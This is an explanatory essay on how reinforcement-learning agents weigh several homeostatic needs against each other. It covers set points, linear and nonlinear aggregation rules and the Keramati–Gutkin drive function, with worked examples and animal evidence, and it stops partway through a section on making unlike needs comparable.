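# Aggregating Multiple Homeostatic Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning

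## Set points, deviations and the problem of combining them

Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps internal conditions, such as temperature, water content and blood sugar, steady as its surroundings change. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a numerical signal. In 2011, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin began a line of work that combines the two. Its agents have internal variables with target values and earn reward by moving those variables towards the targets.

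An agent that regulates one variable only has to learn what helps, such as what to eat or where to find shade. When it regulates several, it can often improve one only by letting another get worse, so it needs a rule for comparing a little thirst with a lot of cold. This rule determines which variables the agent corrects, which it sacrifices for others and which it abandons. Neuroscientists, control engineers and ecologists have all formulated such rules, which give different answers even on very small examples.

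### Needs, set points and tolerance

A need is a variable the agent must keep near a target value, called its set point. Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, describe the biological version as a loop. A sensor measures the variable, an error detector compares the reading with the set point, a controller works out a response, and effectors such as sweat glands or shivering muscles carry it out. A car's cruise control regulates speed in the same way. Many bodily variables are not needs in this sense. Nothing in the body measures heart rate directly, for instance; the nervous system raises or lowers it to keep blood pressure near its set point. A designer who gave heart rate its own set point would interfere with the control of blood pressure, which is the actual need.

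The deviation is the distance of a need from its set point, in either direction. With a set point of 37 °C, bodies at 35 °C and 39 °C both deviate by 2 °C. (Some papers, including *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), use "need" for the deviation itself.) *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formalises homeostasis as minimising the size of the whole vector of deviations. It also offers a variant that adds up deviations on one side only, on the ground that a sated agent has no reason to work its way back to the edge of hunger. This variant suits stored food but not temperature, since overheating and excessive cooling can both be fatal.

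A set point has a tolerance range around it, within which a deviation does no significant harm. Modell and colleagues list normal human ranges of 70 to 110 mg/dl for blood glucose and 34 to 45 mmHg for the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood. The body often reacts well before harm begins. Kakitsuba and Mekjavic (2017), in *Diurnal variation in the core interthreshold zone*, had men in water-cooled suits exercise until they sweated, then sit until they shivered, and recorded their core temperature at both points. The body neither sweats nor shivers between these two temperatures. The gap averaged 0.20 to 0.27 °C in ten men who did this three times in a day, and 0.13 to 0.33 °C in six others who did it on three separate days. Individual readings across both groups ranged from zero to 0.71 °C. This gap is much narrower than the range a person survives without damage, as one would expect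 of a system that has to act early.

Tolerance also depends on the species. Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, cite captive dolphins whose blood carbon dioxide rises from 54 to 84 mmHg during a voluntary breath-hold, far outside the human range. They use the term "selective homeostasis" for an animal holding some variables steady while letting others vary, and dehydration can produce a similar pattern. In *Daily regulation of body temperature rhythm in the camel*, a representative camel's body temperature varied by 2.6 °C over a day when it had water, 4.73 °C on the nineteenth day without water, and 2.4 °C on the first day it drank again. Because sweating uses water, the camel appears to regulate its temperature less tightly to conserve water. Lizards may make the same trade-off. In *Dehydration constrains thermoregulation and space use in lizards*, dehydrated animals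 stayed colder on average than hydrated ones with the same access to warmth.

### A reward with one entry per need

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy is how it chooses actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, and the value of a policy is its average return. Value is a single number, so for any two policies, either one has the higher value or they tie.

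Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the version for several objectives. The reward becomes a vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry per objective, and so does the value:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{r}_{t}\Big]$$

For a homeostatic agent, the entries of the vector might be minus the deviation in food, minus the deviation in water, and so on. Such vectors have no natural total order. One policy can be better for food and worse for water, and arithmetic alone does not determine which is better overall.

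Two policies are easy to compare when one Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. Suppose an agent needs food, water and warmth, and its deviations from the three set points are already in comparable units. It can follow one of three plans. Neglect leaves deviations of (0, 0, 5), with food and water at their set points and warmth far from its own. Middle leaves (1, 1, 4), and Even leaves (3, 3, 3). A fourth plan with (1, 1, 5) could be ruled out, since Neglect and Middle both dominate it. None of the three named plans dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal.

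To choose among options, the agent needs an aggregation rule, which combines several deviations or objective values into one ranking. Hayes and colleagues write this rule as a function $u$ from the value vector to a single number. The simplest rule is the linear sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the results.

### Three places to combine

The agent can combine needs at three points in its learning, and the same formula can lead to different behaviour at each.

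The agent can combine the deviations in the reward, turning them into one number at every step and then learning with a standard algorithm. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function works this way. The drive is a single number that is zero when every need is at its set point, and the reward is the fall in drive. This approach is the easiest to build, but it treats every moment as a separate trade-off, which suits immediate harm such as a burn but not harm that builds up over time, such as a slow poison.

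The second place to apply the rule is the long-run value. The agent adds up each need separately over one or many whole runs, then applies the rule to the totals.

The third point at which the needs can be combined is the choice between actions. The agent learns a separate estimate for each need of what each action leads to, and applies the combining rule only when it has to act. A human can then read these estimates. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. With one combined value, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451, whereas with separate values it can report that swerving would have raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, which the owner can dispute. A designer can also change the rule without restarting training, though the existing estimates assume the agent behaves as it did under the old rule.

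If the rule is a linear sum, all three places give the same best policy. For any other rule the best policies can differ, because a non-linear function of a sum is generally not the sum of the function's values. Suppose the rule multiplies two objectives, and an agent that has already collected 3 of the first and none of the second can now add either 2 more of the first or 1 of the second. If the rule is applied only to future rewards, both options score zero (2 × 0 and 0 × 1). If it is applied to the totals, the first option still scores zero (5 × 0) but the second scores 3 (3 × 1). The agent therefore has to remember what it has already collected, and the Bellman equation, the recursion most learning algorithms rely on, no longer holds for the combined score.

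An old objection to multi-objective reinforcement learning is that a multi-objective agent is only a single-objective agent with a complicated objective. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one scalar signal. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) reply in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the conversion takes two steps: choosing a function that combines the objectives, then building a single-reward problem whose rewards add up to that function's value. If the function is non-linear, the second step can require including the agent's whole history in the state, which may make the problem too large to solve. The objection is therefore fair in theory, but a much weaker reason to build single-objective agents in practice.

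### Average first, or rule first?

In the second of those places, the agent has a further choice because outcomes are uncertain. It can average over the possible outcomes and apply the rule to the average (scalarised expected returns), or apply the rule to each outcome and average the results (expected scalarised returns).

Roijers and colleagues show the difference with a choice between two actions. One is a gamble that leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3), each with probability one half. The other always leads to (1, 1). The rule again multiplies the two objectives. Without discounting, the gamble averages (1.5, 1.5). If the rule is applied after averaging, the gamble is worth 2.25 and the certain outcome is worth 1, so the agent should gamble. If the rule is applied before averaging, the gamble is worth zero because both of its outcomes multiply to zero, so the agent should take the certain outcome.

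Neither order is a mistake. Roijers and colleagues recommend averaging first when the same user runs the policy many times and the returns accumulate, and applying the rule first when each run stands alone, as for a patient who gets one course of treatment. Needs with a set point make the stakes plain. Suppose a shelter is 10 degrees too hot on half the nights and 10 degrees too cold on the rest. Its average signed error is zero, and the square of that is zero. The average of the squared errors is 100. In general

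$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = (\mathbb{E}[x])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x),$$

so averaging first throws away the variance, and the variance is what kills the animal in the shelter. A body can average over a few hours of hunger. It cannot average over a month without water.

In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) studied the problem with a small scheduling experiment. Three workers share three tasks for thirty days. The tasks carry toxic doses of 70, 25 and 10 units a day, and the workers' skills reduce the dose they receive by 75%, 60% and 20%. An S-shaped curve converts each worker's dose into a score, near 1 when the dose is safe and near 0 when it is harmful. The curve's midpoint is 25 units for a day and 400 for a month. The three workers' scores are then added.

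The agent that learned from daily scores mostly kept each worker on the task that suited their skill. Without the problem's random noise, the workers' daily doses would be 17.5, 10 and 8, all under the daily limit, but the first worker would take in 525 units over thirty days. The agent that learned from each month's score rotated the workers and kept all three around 400, though some daily doses exceeded 25. The agent that learned from the score of the average month rotated the two skilled workers and, in the researchers' word, "sacrificed" the novice.

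The shape of the curve partly explains this. A worker on 600 units a month already scores about 0.02, so raising that to the 1,680 units that the worst task would give the novice over the month barely lowers the total. A fourth agent, which multiplied the daily, monthly and long-run scores together, gave the novice the worst task even more often. It still added the workers' scores within each timescale, so neglecting one worker lowered any factor by at most a third. The experiment is a proof of concept with three random seeds, and each criterion had its own learning algorithm, so some of the differences may come from the algorithms, but the calculation of the 525 units doesn't depend on the seeds or the algorithms.

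### Two rules, three plans

Any aggregation rule can usefully be judged by the rate at which it trades one need for another, whether it can leave a need unmet indefinitely, and whether it will push a satisfied need off its set point to help one that is worse off.

What counts as harm depends on the set point. Yoshida and colleagues describe fever as a temporary move away from the optimal body temperature that helps the immune system recover sooner and reduces the total deviation over time. Modell and colleagues treat fever as a change in the set point, so a feverish body at its new target does not deviate at all.

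Fixed set points let us give each of the three plans a definite score. We start with two scoring rules, the sum of the deviations and the sum of their squares. Under each rule, the plan with the lowest score is preferred.

| Plan | Food, water, warmth | Sum of deviations | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0, 0, 5 | **5** | 25 |
| Middle | 1, 1, 4 | 6 | **18** |
| Even | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 27 |

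Even wins under neither, although its worst deviation is the smallest, which is what a maximin rule goes by.

The plain sum counts a unit of deviation equally in every need, however large the deviation already is. Going from Neglect to Middle reduces the deviation in warmth by one unit but adds two units elsewhere, so Neglect stays ahead. If the cold is ten times worse, with plans of (0, 0, 50) and (1, 1, 49), neglect still has the lower sum, 50 to 51. The answer to the second question is therefore yes, since warmth can go unmet for as long as improving it by one unit adds more than one unit of deviation elsewhere. Minimising the sum will also disturb satisfied needs when doing so lowers the total. For example, Neglect would lose to a plan of (1, 1, 2), which scores 4.

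Changing the weights can change the choice. Middle wins if warmth counts more than twice as much as food and water, and Even wins if it counts more than four times as much. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if policies may pick actions at random, every Pareto-optimal point is best under some weights, because the set of values such policies can achieve is convex. Specialists had believed for more than a decade that no choice of weights could reach certain Pareto-optimal policies. The right weights are still hard to find. Nearly all weights lead to a corner of the set, where the policy is deterministic, and reaching a compromise between corners takes exact weights, which a tiny error spoils. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to the reward. Even then, an agent that eats or drinks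 at random balances its needs only on average, which guarantees little, as the shelter example shows.

Under the sum of squares, the tradeoff between needs depends on the size of their deviations. A small increase in a deviation of size $x$ raises the sum by about $2x$ per unit, so a small change in warmth at 4 changes the sum four times as much as the same change in food at 1. Going from Neglect to Middle lowers the warmth term from 25 to 16 and raises the food and water terms from 0 to 1 each, so the sum falls by 7. Going on to Even lowers the warmth term from 16 to 9 but raises the food and water terms from 1 to 9 each, so the sum rises by 9. Middle therefore has the lowest sum of the three, although it moves food and water off their set points. The rule can also leave a need unmet if its deviation is moderate and correcting it would push other needs too far from their set points. If the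 only alternative to (0, 0, 5) were (4, 4, 0), the scores would be 25 and 32, and the agent would stay cold.

The comparison so far counts every deviation, however small. If each need has a tolerance range of one unit and only the distance beyond it counts, the deviations become (0, 0, 4) for Neglect, (0, 0, 3) for Middle and (2, 2, 2) for Even. The plain sums are then 4, 3 and 6, so Middle now has the lowest sum instead of Neglect. The sums of squares are 16, 9 and 12, so Middle is still lowest, and Even moves ahead of Neglect.

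## Hunger and thirst as one distance: the Keramati–Gutkin drive function

The sum of squares belongs to a family of rules from neuroscience. Reinforcement learning takes rewards as given, but a food pellet is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, so the reward must depend partly on the rat's internal state. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need, a theory known as drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) turned Hull's idea into a formula that a learning algorithm can use. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) added simulations and compared them with animal experiments.

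### From deviations to reward

Write $x_i$ for the deviation of need $i$. The drive is the $m$-th root of the summed $n$-th powers of the deviations, and the reward for a step is the fall in drive over that step:

$$D=\Big(\sum_i x_i^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m},\qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

With $n=m=2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the agent's internal state to its set point, in a space with one axis per need. The worked examples below use $n=4$ and $m=2$, so that the drive from a single need is the square of its deviation. An agent that is three units short of food and at its set point for every other need has a drive of 9. Eating one unit lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 5, and eating three units lowers it to 0, for a reward of 9. Eating seven units would leave the agent four units overfed, with a drive of 16 and a reward of −7.

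Digestion takes hours, and learning works badly with rewards that arrive so late. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the animal estimates from taste and smell how a food will change its internal state, and computes the reward from that estimate. This assumption answers an old objection to Hull, that food delivered straight into a vein reduces need but does not reward. It also fits an experiment by McFarland (1969), in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach.

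The estimate can be wrong, and then the agent regulates to the wrong level. Keramati and Gutkin model very palatable food by adding a constant bonus $T$ to the reward for each portion of size $K$. For one need with a squared drive, this has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$. With portions of one unit and a bonus of 4, the agent keeps itself two units above its original set point. Adding a small fixed reward for some useful act to a homeostatic agent carries the same risk.

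### Why maximising this reward keeps the body stable

Suppose the drive takes the values $D_0, D_1, D_2, \dots$ over a run. The discounted sum of rewards is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\gamma^2(D_2-D_3)+\dots$$

Every drive after $D_0$ appears twice, first as a cost and one step later as a gain with slightly less weight. Collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = D_0-(1-\gamma)\big(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2 D_3+\dots\big)$$

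The agent cannot change $D_0$, and $1-\gamma$ is positive when the agent discounts, so the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of drives.

Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the set point. It also holds for runs that never end, provided the drive stays bounded. If a run stops early at drive $D_w$, the leftover term is $\gamma^{w-1}D_w$, which equals what the agent would have lost by staying at $D_w$ forever. Under drive reduction, dying in a bad state therefore lowers the return as much as remaining in it. If the agent were instead penalized by its drive at every step, it could reduce its total penalty by dying, because the penalties would stop.

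Without discounting, $1-\gamma$ is zero and the sum reduces to the starting drive minus the final drive. For example, an agent could go from a drive of 4 directly to 0, or climb to 8 first. With $\gamma=0.9$, the direct route earns 4 and the detour earns $-4+0.9\times 8=3.2$. With $\gamma=1$, both earn 4, so the agent has no reason to avoid the detour, however dangerous it is.

Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals discount the future at all, arguing that they must do so to stay stable. They illustrate it with an hour's walk over a hill, where height stands for drive, and write that without discounting the summed height depends only on where the walk starts and ends. That is true of the sum of the climbs and descents, but not of the summed height. An hour on the valley floor adds up to less height than an hour on the ridge, with or without discounting. Discounting is necessary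 here because the agent is rewarded for changes in drive. An agent penalized for the level of its drive would avoid the detour without discounting, though it would then have the problem with dying.

eLife first rejected Keramati and Gutkin's paper, then published it with the reviewers' reports. One reviewer raised a different objection to the same argument. An animal that heats itself to 45 °C cannot recover, the reviewer argued, so the detour that discounting rules out is already impossible. The reviewer thought an uncertain future was a much more plausible reason to discount. Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only explanation.

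The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues connects the reward to reward shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best. The connection takes one line of algebra:

$$D_t-D_{t+1}=\big(D_t-\gamma D_{t+1}\big)-(1-\gamma)D_{t+1}$$

The discounted total of the first bracket is $D_0$ whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a small penalty on the level of the drive. The first bracket still helps with learning, because it gives the agent immediate feedback on whether a step reduced the drive.

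The proof doesn't use the powers or the root, so it would also hold for the plain sum of deviations, the single worst deviation, or any other function that is zero at the set point and positive elsewhere. Another reviewer complained that Keramati and Gutkin had in effect assumed their result by defining reward as they did, which is a fair point about the equivalence. Only $n$ and $m$ determine how the drive function weighs thirst against cold.

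### What the two exponents do

Let $S$ be the sum of the $n$-th powers, so that $D=S^{1/m}$. By the chain rule, a small improvement in need $j$ lowers the drive, per unit, by

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_j}=\frac{n}{m}\;S^{\frac1m-1}\;x_j^{\,n-1}$$

The ratio of this expression for two needs is $(x_j/x_k)^{n-1}$, which determines which need the agent should relieve first. How strongly the larger deviation takes priority depends only on $n$. Setting $n=1$ gives the same trade-offs as a plain sum, and $n=2$ gives those of a sum of squares. With $n=4$, relieving a need that is four times as far from its setpoint as another is worth 64 times as much per unit.

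The table gives the drive for the three plans, with deviations of (0, 0, 5), (1, 1, 4) and (3, 3, 3) in food, water and warmth. In most columns $m$ equals $n$, which keeps the drive in the same units as the deviations. The lowest drive in each column is in bold.

| Plan | n = m = 1 | n = m = 2 | n = m = 4 | n = 4, m = 2 | n = m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | **5** | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
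| Middle | 6 | **4.24** | 4.01 | 16.06 | 4.00 |
| Even | 9 | 5.20 | **3.95** | **15.59** | **3.17** |

The preferred plan changes from Neglect to Middle when $n$ passes about 1.3, and from Middle to Even at about 3.8. At $n=4$ Even beats Middle only narrowly, with 243 against 258 before taking the root. As $n$ grows further, the largest deviation dominates the sum, and with $m=n$ the drive approaches that deviation alone. A designer can therefore move gradually from adding up deviations to serving the worst need first by changing one number.

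The exponent $n$ also limits how far the agent will neglect one need to serve the others. Suppose there are $N$ needs, and the worst deviation is $a$ under one plan and $b$ under another. The sum is at least $a^n$ for the first plan and at most $Nb^n$ for the second, so the agent will never choose the first plan if $a$ exceeds $N^{1/n}b$. For three needs, the factor $N^{1/n}$ is 3 when $n=1$, 1.73 when $n=2$ and 1.32 when $n=4$. An agent with $n=4$ will therefore accept a worst deviation up to about a third larger than necessary if this reduces the other deviations enough.

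Satisfied needs move away from their set points to make this possible, as food and water did when minimizing the sum of squares led to Middle, because for any $n$ above 1 the first small deviation adds almost nothing to the sum. With $n=4$, a need that is half a unit off adds 0.06 and one that is two units off adds 16. High powers thus produce something like a tolerance range without anyone having to define its edges, but its width depends on the units, which is a problem if they were chosen without thought.

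The exponent $m$ cannot change which of two internal states has the lower drive, because taking a root preserves order, as the two columns with $n=4$ show. But $m$ does change how much a given improvement is worth, through the factor $S^{1/m-1}$. When $m=1$, this factor equals one, and the value of relieving thirst does not depend on how cold the agent is. When $m$ is above 1, the factor shrinks as $S$ grows, so a severe need reduces the value of relieving the others.

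With $n=4$ and $m=2$, an agent that is three units short of water and has no other need gains $9-4=5$ from one unit of water. If it is also five units too cold, the same water lowers the drive only from 26.57 to 25.32, a gain of 1.25. This reduction doesn't change the tradeoff between water and warmth, since it scales both by the same factor, but it does affect how water compares with anything outside the drive. If fetching water carries an effort penalty of 2, an agent that looks one step ahead will fetch it when only thirsty. When also cold, it will wait until it is four units short of water, even if no warmth is available.

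Because the agent adds up its drive over time, the ratio $n/m$ also determines how it compares a large, brief deviation with a smaller, longer one. Suppose one need is off by 4 today and 0 tomorrow, or by 2 on both days. Without discounting, the two totals are equal when $n=m$. They are 16 and 8 when $n=4$ and $m=2$, and 256 and 32 when $n=4$ and $m=1$. So $m$ does affect choices, but only those between sequences of states or between gambles.

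Keramati and Gutkin offer one interpretation of the drive that gives $m$ some meaning. They treat the drive as surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the animal in a given state, so this probability is proportional to $e^{-D}$. If $m=1$, $e^{-D}$ splits into a product with one factor per need, so the needs vary independently. If $m>1$, it does not split, and a deviation in one need is less surprising when the animal is already far off in another.

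### Which letter is which

The published papers differ in how they use $m$ and $n$, so combining a condition from one with a formula from another can give the wrong agent. The 2011 paper has the formula above and correctly calls $m=n=2$ the Euclidean, or straight-line, case. But it states its predictions "for all m > n > 2", which has $m$ and $n$ reversed. With $m=4$ and $n=3$, the drive from one need is $x^{3/4}$. A unit of food then reduces drive by 1 for an agent one unit short, but by only 0.52 for an agent five units short, so the agent would value food less the hungrier it was.

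The 2014 paper corrects the condition to $n>m>1$, so the power $n* must be larger than the root $m$, and both must be larger than 1. It then calls $m=n=1$ Euclidean, but that setting gives the plain sum of the deviations, known as the city-block distance. A case in its appendix is labeled $m/n=1$ but computed with squares, which for a single need requires $n=2m$. The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues swaps the letters, so its condition $m>n>1$ means the same as the 2014 one.

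Keramati and Gutkin's 2014 paper also contains a sign error. It correctly states that deprivation in one need inhibits the reward from satisfying another, but the inequality printed beneath that sentence has the derivative greater than zero. The 2011 paper and the 2025 review correctly print it as less than zero. Differentiating the marginal relief of need $j$ with respect to $S$, with $x_j$ held fixed, gives a factor of $\frac1m-1$, which is negative for $m>1$.

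### Four predictions and their evidence

With $n>m>1$, Keramati and Gutkin derive four properties of the reward for an animal below its set points. A larger portion is worth more. A given portion is worth more to a more deprived animal, and less to an animal that also has an unrelated need. The reward grows more slowly as the portion gets larger, which makes the animal risk-averse.

Each inequality in the condition does a separate job. That larger portions are worth more follows from almost any drive, as long as the animal does not overshoot. The effect of unrelated needs requires $m>1$. The deprivation effect and risk aversion are two sides of a single fact, that the drive curves upwards along each need. Its second derivative in $x_j$ is a positive factor times

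$$(n-1)\big(S-x_j^{\,n}\big)+\Big(\frac nm-1\Big)x_j^{\,n}$$

If other needs are unmet, the first term makes this positive. If $j$ is the only need, the sign depends on the second term, which is positive only when $n > m$. With the Euclidean distance, a need on its own produces neither effect.

The evidence for dose and deprivation comes from progressive-ratio experiments, in which a rat must press a lever more times for each successive reward. The point where the rat gives up, its breakpoint, measures how much it wants the reward. Rats have higher breakpoints for bigger rewards, and for food when they are hungrier. Both results are solid, but many other theories predict them too, including simple models that multiply a food's fixed value by the animal's hunger.

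Keramati and Gutkin justify risk aversion mostly by its wide acceptance in psychology and economics, but they also run a simulation. An agent moves between two compartments that both supply, on average, as much energy as it burns, but one supplies it erratically. The agent learns to stay in the steady compartment because frequent small deviations are penalized less in total than rare large ones. The shelter that was too hot or too cold on alternate nights posed the same problem.

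The third prediction depends most on how needs combine. Here the 2011 paper cites a review of experiments by Dickinson and Balleine, in which thirst weakens animals' learned responses for food, hunger weakens their responses for water, a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. However, many of these needs affect each other physically. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility*, a review of work on fruit flies, cites an experiment in which mildly starved flies ate less sugar if they were also short of water. It notes that sugar raises the concentration of the blood and so makes thirst worse. An agent with $m=1$ would also eat less in that situation, because the meal reduces hunger but increases thirst. Sex raises a different difficulty, because Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards that act on a regulated bodily variable.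 A clean test of $m>1$ requires two needs that do not affect each other physically, which rules out most of the classic pairs.

Habits complicate this further, because animals repeat them without re-evaluating their consequences. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that when the internal state shifts, the brain scales all habitual values by the ratio of the new total drive to the old. A hungrier rat would then press harder for water as well as for food, the opposite of the inhibition just described. They argue that this shortcut gives sensible behaviour only if every deviation has grown in the same proportion. A single drive value doesn't identify which need has changed, which is one reason other researchers have given each need its own learner.

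### Acting early and staying away from the edge

Hull's theory had trouble explaining animals that act before any need arises. Rats that regularly receive alcohol after a signal learn to counter the drop in body temperature that the alcohol causes. Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) measured temperature for two hours after daily injections and found a clear drop on the first day that disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the signal without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 500 agents that could raise their temperature at the signal or do nothing, and the agents learned to raise it.

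Keramati and Gutkin (2011) work out how large such a response should be. An animal at its set point is warned that cold will soon lower its temperature by $l$, and it can shiver beforehand to raise its temperature by $k$. Its temperature is then off by $k$ before the cold arrives and by $l-k$ afterwards. By the equivalence, the best $k$ minimises $D(k)+\gamma D(l-k)$. They conclude that for $\gamma$ close to 1 the animal should raise its temperature by about $l/2$ in advance, since two moderate deviations produce less total drive than one large one.

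The best advance response also depends on the exponents. With $n=4$, $m=2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, it is 47% of $l$. If $n=m$, the quantity to minimise becomes $k+\gamma(l-k)$, which is smallest at $k=0$, so the animal should wait for the cold and undergo the full temperature drop then. Discounting favours later deviations, and when $n=m$ the drive has no upward curve to offset this.

Learning by trial and error is dangerous here because an agent could discover that extreme states are bad only by visiting them. To test how far a learning agent would stray, Keramati and Gutkin gave an agent a single internal variable with a set point of 0, started it at 30, and let it move one unit up or down at each step with no prior knowledge. Over a million steps it never went beyond 40. They then ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, and the largest deviation any of them reached was 61. If the agents had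 moved at random, they would typically have drifted about 39 units over 1,500 steps, and thousands of them would have passed 100.

The agents stay close because each step away from the set point brings an immediate punishment, which makes them less likely to take that step again. Keramati and Gutkin report that the result is not very sensitive to the settings. It held with $m=n=1$, with $\gamma=0$ and with $\gamma=1$, which suggests that it depends little on the long-run equivalence. The result does not guarantee safety, because the bound was twice the starting deviation and the agents had no information about which states were fatal. A fatal limit at 50 could have killed some of them. The simulation has only one need, but Keramati and Gutkin state that the property carries over to several needs, where an agent can deviate in many more directions.

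### Tests and later versions

Several recent experiments bear on the formula. Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system*, deprived mice first of water, then of salt, then of water again. They gave the mice single drops of water or salt water while recording from midbrain neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that many neuroscientists think signals how much better or worse an outcome is than expected. When the mice were thirsty, activity rose for water, while for concentrated salt water it rose briefly and then fell below baseline. When they were short of salt, activity instead rose for salt water and fell for plain water, which dilutes the body's remaining salt.

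A drive-reduction model reproduced these patterns. In simulated thirsty mice, a weaker salt solution gave a small positive signal because the water helped more than the salt hurt, while a solution 2.5 times as strong gave a negative signal. The model's signal thus combined the effects of a single drop on two deviations. The negative signals are also evidence against models that multiply a fixed value by the animal's deprivation, in which a drop the animal does not need can be worthless but not harmful. Keramati and Gutkin had predicted in 2014 that an outcome large enough to overshoot the set point would be punishing. However, the match with the mouse data is qualitative and does not determine $n$ or $m$.

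In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to one port when they heard a food tone and to another when they heard a water tone. After a night without food, the dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the food tone than to the water tone (7.6 versus 4.6 standard deviations). After a night without water, they responded more strongly to the water tone. This shows the deprivation effect in the same animals and the same session.

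The results on unrelated needs are weaker. In recordings from single neurons, the response to the water tone averaged 1.93 in sated mice and 1.57 after a night without food. When the researchers artificially activated the brain's hunger neurons in sated mice, it averaged 1.45, which did not differ significantly from 1.93. Both averages are lower than 1.93, as $m>1$ implies. But these mice were not thirsty, and the formula assigns no value to water when thirst is already met, so there was no value for hunger to reduce. A better test would use mice that are thirsty throughout and hungry only half the time.

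*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) describes mice that were both hungry and thirsty choosing freely between food and water at equal distances. They ate or drank in long bouts and switched at random moments. An agent that always relieved the larger marginal need would instead alternate frequently once the two marginal needs were about equal, unless switching carried a penalty. The drive function gives the value of food and water at each moment, but something else seems to make the animal stick with its choice.

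Nutrition research may offer the best way to measure $n$. Biologists give an animal a single food with the wrong balance of two nutrients, so that it has to eat too much of one or too little of the other, and record where it stops. Suppose the target is 10 units of each nutrient and each bite supplies one unit of protein and two of carbohydrate. An agent that adds up deviations ($n=1$) stops after 5 bites, with carbohydrate exactly right and protein 5 short. With $n=2$ it stops after 6, with deviations of 4 and 2. With $n=4$ it stops at about 6.4, and as $n$ grows it approaches 6.7, where both deviations are 3.3. Different species stop at different points, and $n=2$ and a very large $n$ would produce two standard patterns in this field, closest distance and equal distance.

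Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, obtained the same patterns in a different way. They trained a simulated four-legged animal to forage for two nutrients. The reward was always the fall in squared distance from the set point, minus a small penalty for posture and effort, but they varied the metabolism. The agent followed the closest-distance pattern when its body handled the nutrients separately, and the equal-distance pattern when a surplus of one could make up for a shortage of the other. Changing the weights on the two nutrients also changed the pattern. So we can infer $n$ from the point where an animal stops eating only if we know how its body converts one nutrient into another.

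The squared distance in that study corresponds to $n=2$ and $m=1$. The squared deviations add, so the relief from meeting one need no longer depends on the state of the others. This drive is convenient for training neural networks, but it violates the condition $m>1$, so these agents lack the inhibition between needs that Keramati and Gutkin presented as one of the model's four successes.

Other researchers have changed parts of the model around the drive function. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, note that the original model's internal state doesn't change when the agent does nothing, so an agent that reaches its set point can stay there forever. In their model, the internal state drifts in continuous time, as a body's does when it burns energy, and they show that the equivalence between reward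 and stability still holds. In an October 2025 preprint, *Gradual proactive regulation of body state by reinforcement learning of homeostasis*, the agent can adjust the size of its anticipatory response trial by trial, whereas the 2014 agents could only choose whether to respond.

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, extended the drive to include another agent's hunger. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. The agent did not learn to share when it could observe the partner's hunger but its drive covered only its own. It did learn to share when the researchers added the partner's drive to its own with a weight of 0.5. In their versions with squared drives, the marginal reward is $2x$ for relieving the agent's own hunger $x$ and $y$ for relieving the partner's hunger $y$. Ignoring the effort of carrying the food, the agent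 should therefore share once its partner is more than twice as hungry as it is.

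## Making unlike needs comparable: Bryson's rule and desirability functions

The drive function adds deviations together, which makes sense only if they are in comparable units. The three plans met this condition by assumption, but real needs rarely do. Suppose a care robot looks after a patient's body temperature and blood glucose as well as its own battery. The patient is 1 °C too warm and 3 mmol/L above the glucose target, and the battery is 20 percentage points below its target charge. The squares of these numbers are 1, 9 and 400, so the battery accounts for 98% of the total and the robot heads for its charger. If the programmer had recorded the same battery shortfall as 0.2 of a full charge, its square would be 0.04, and the robot would almost ignore the battery.

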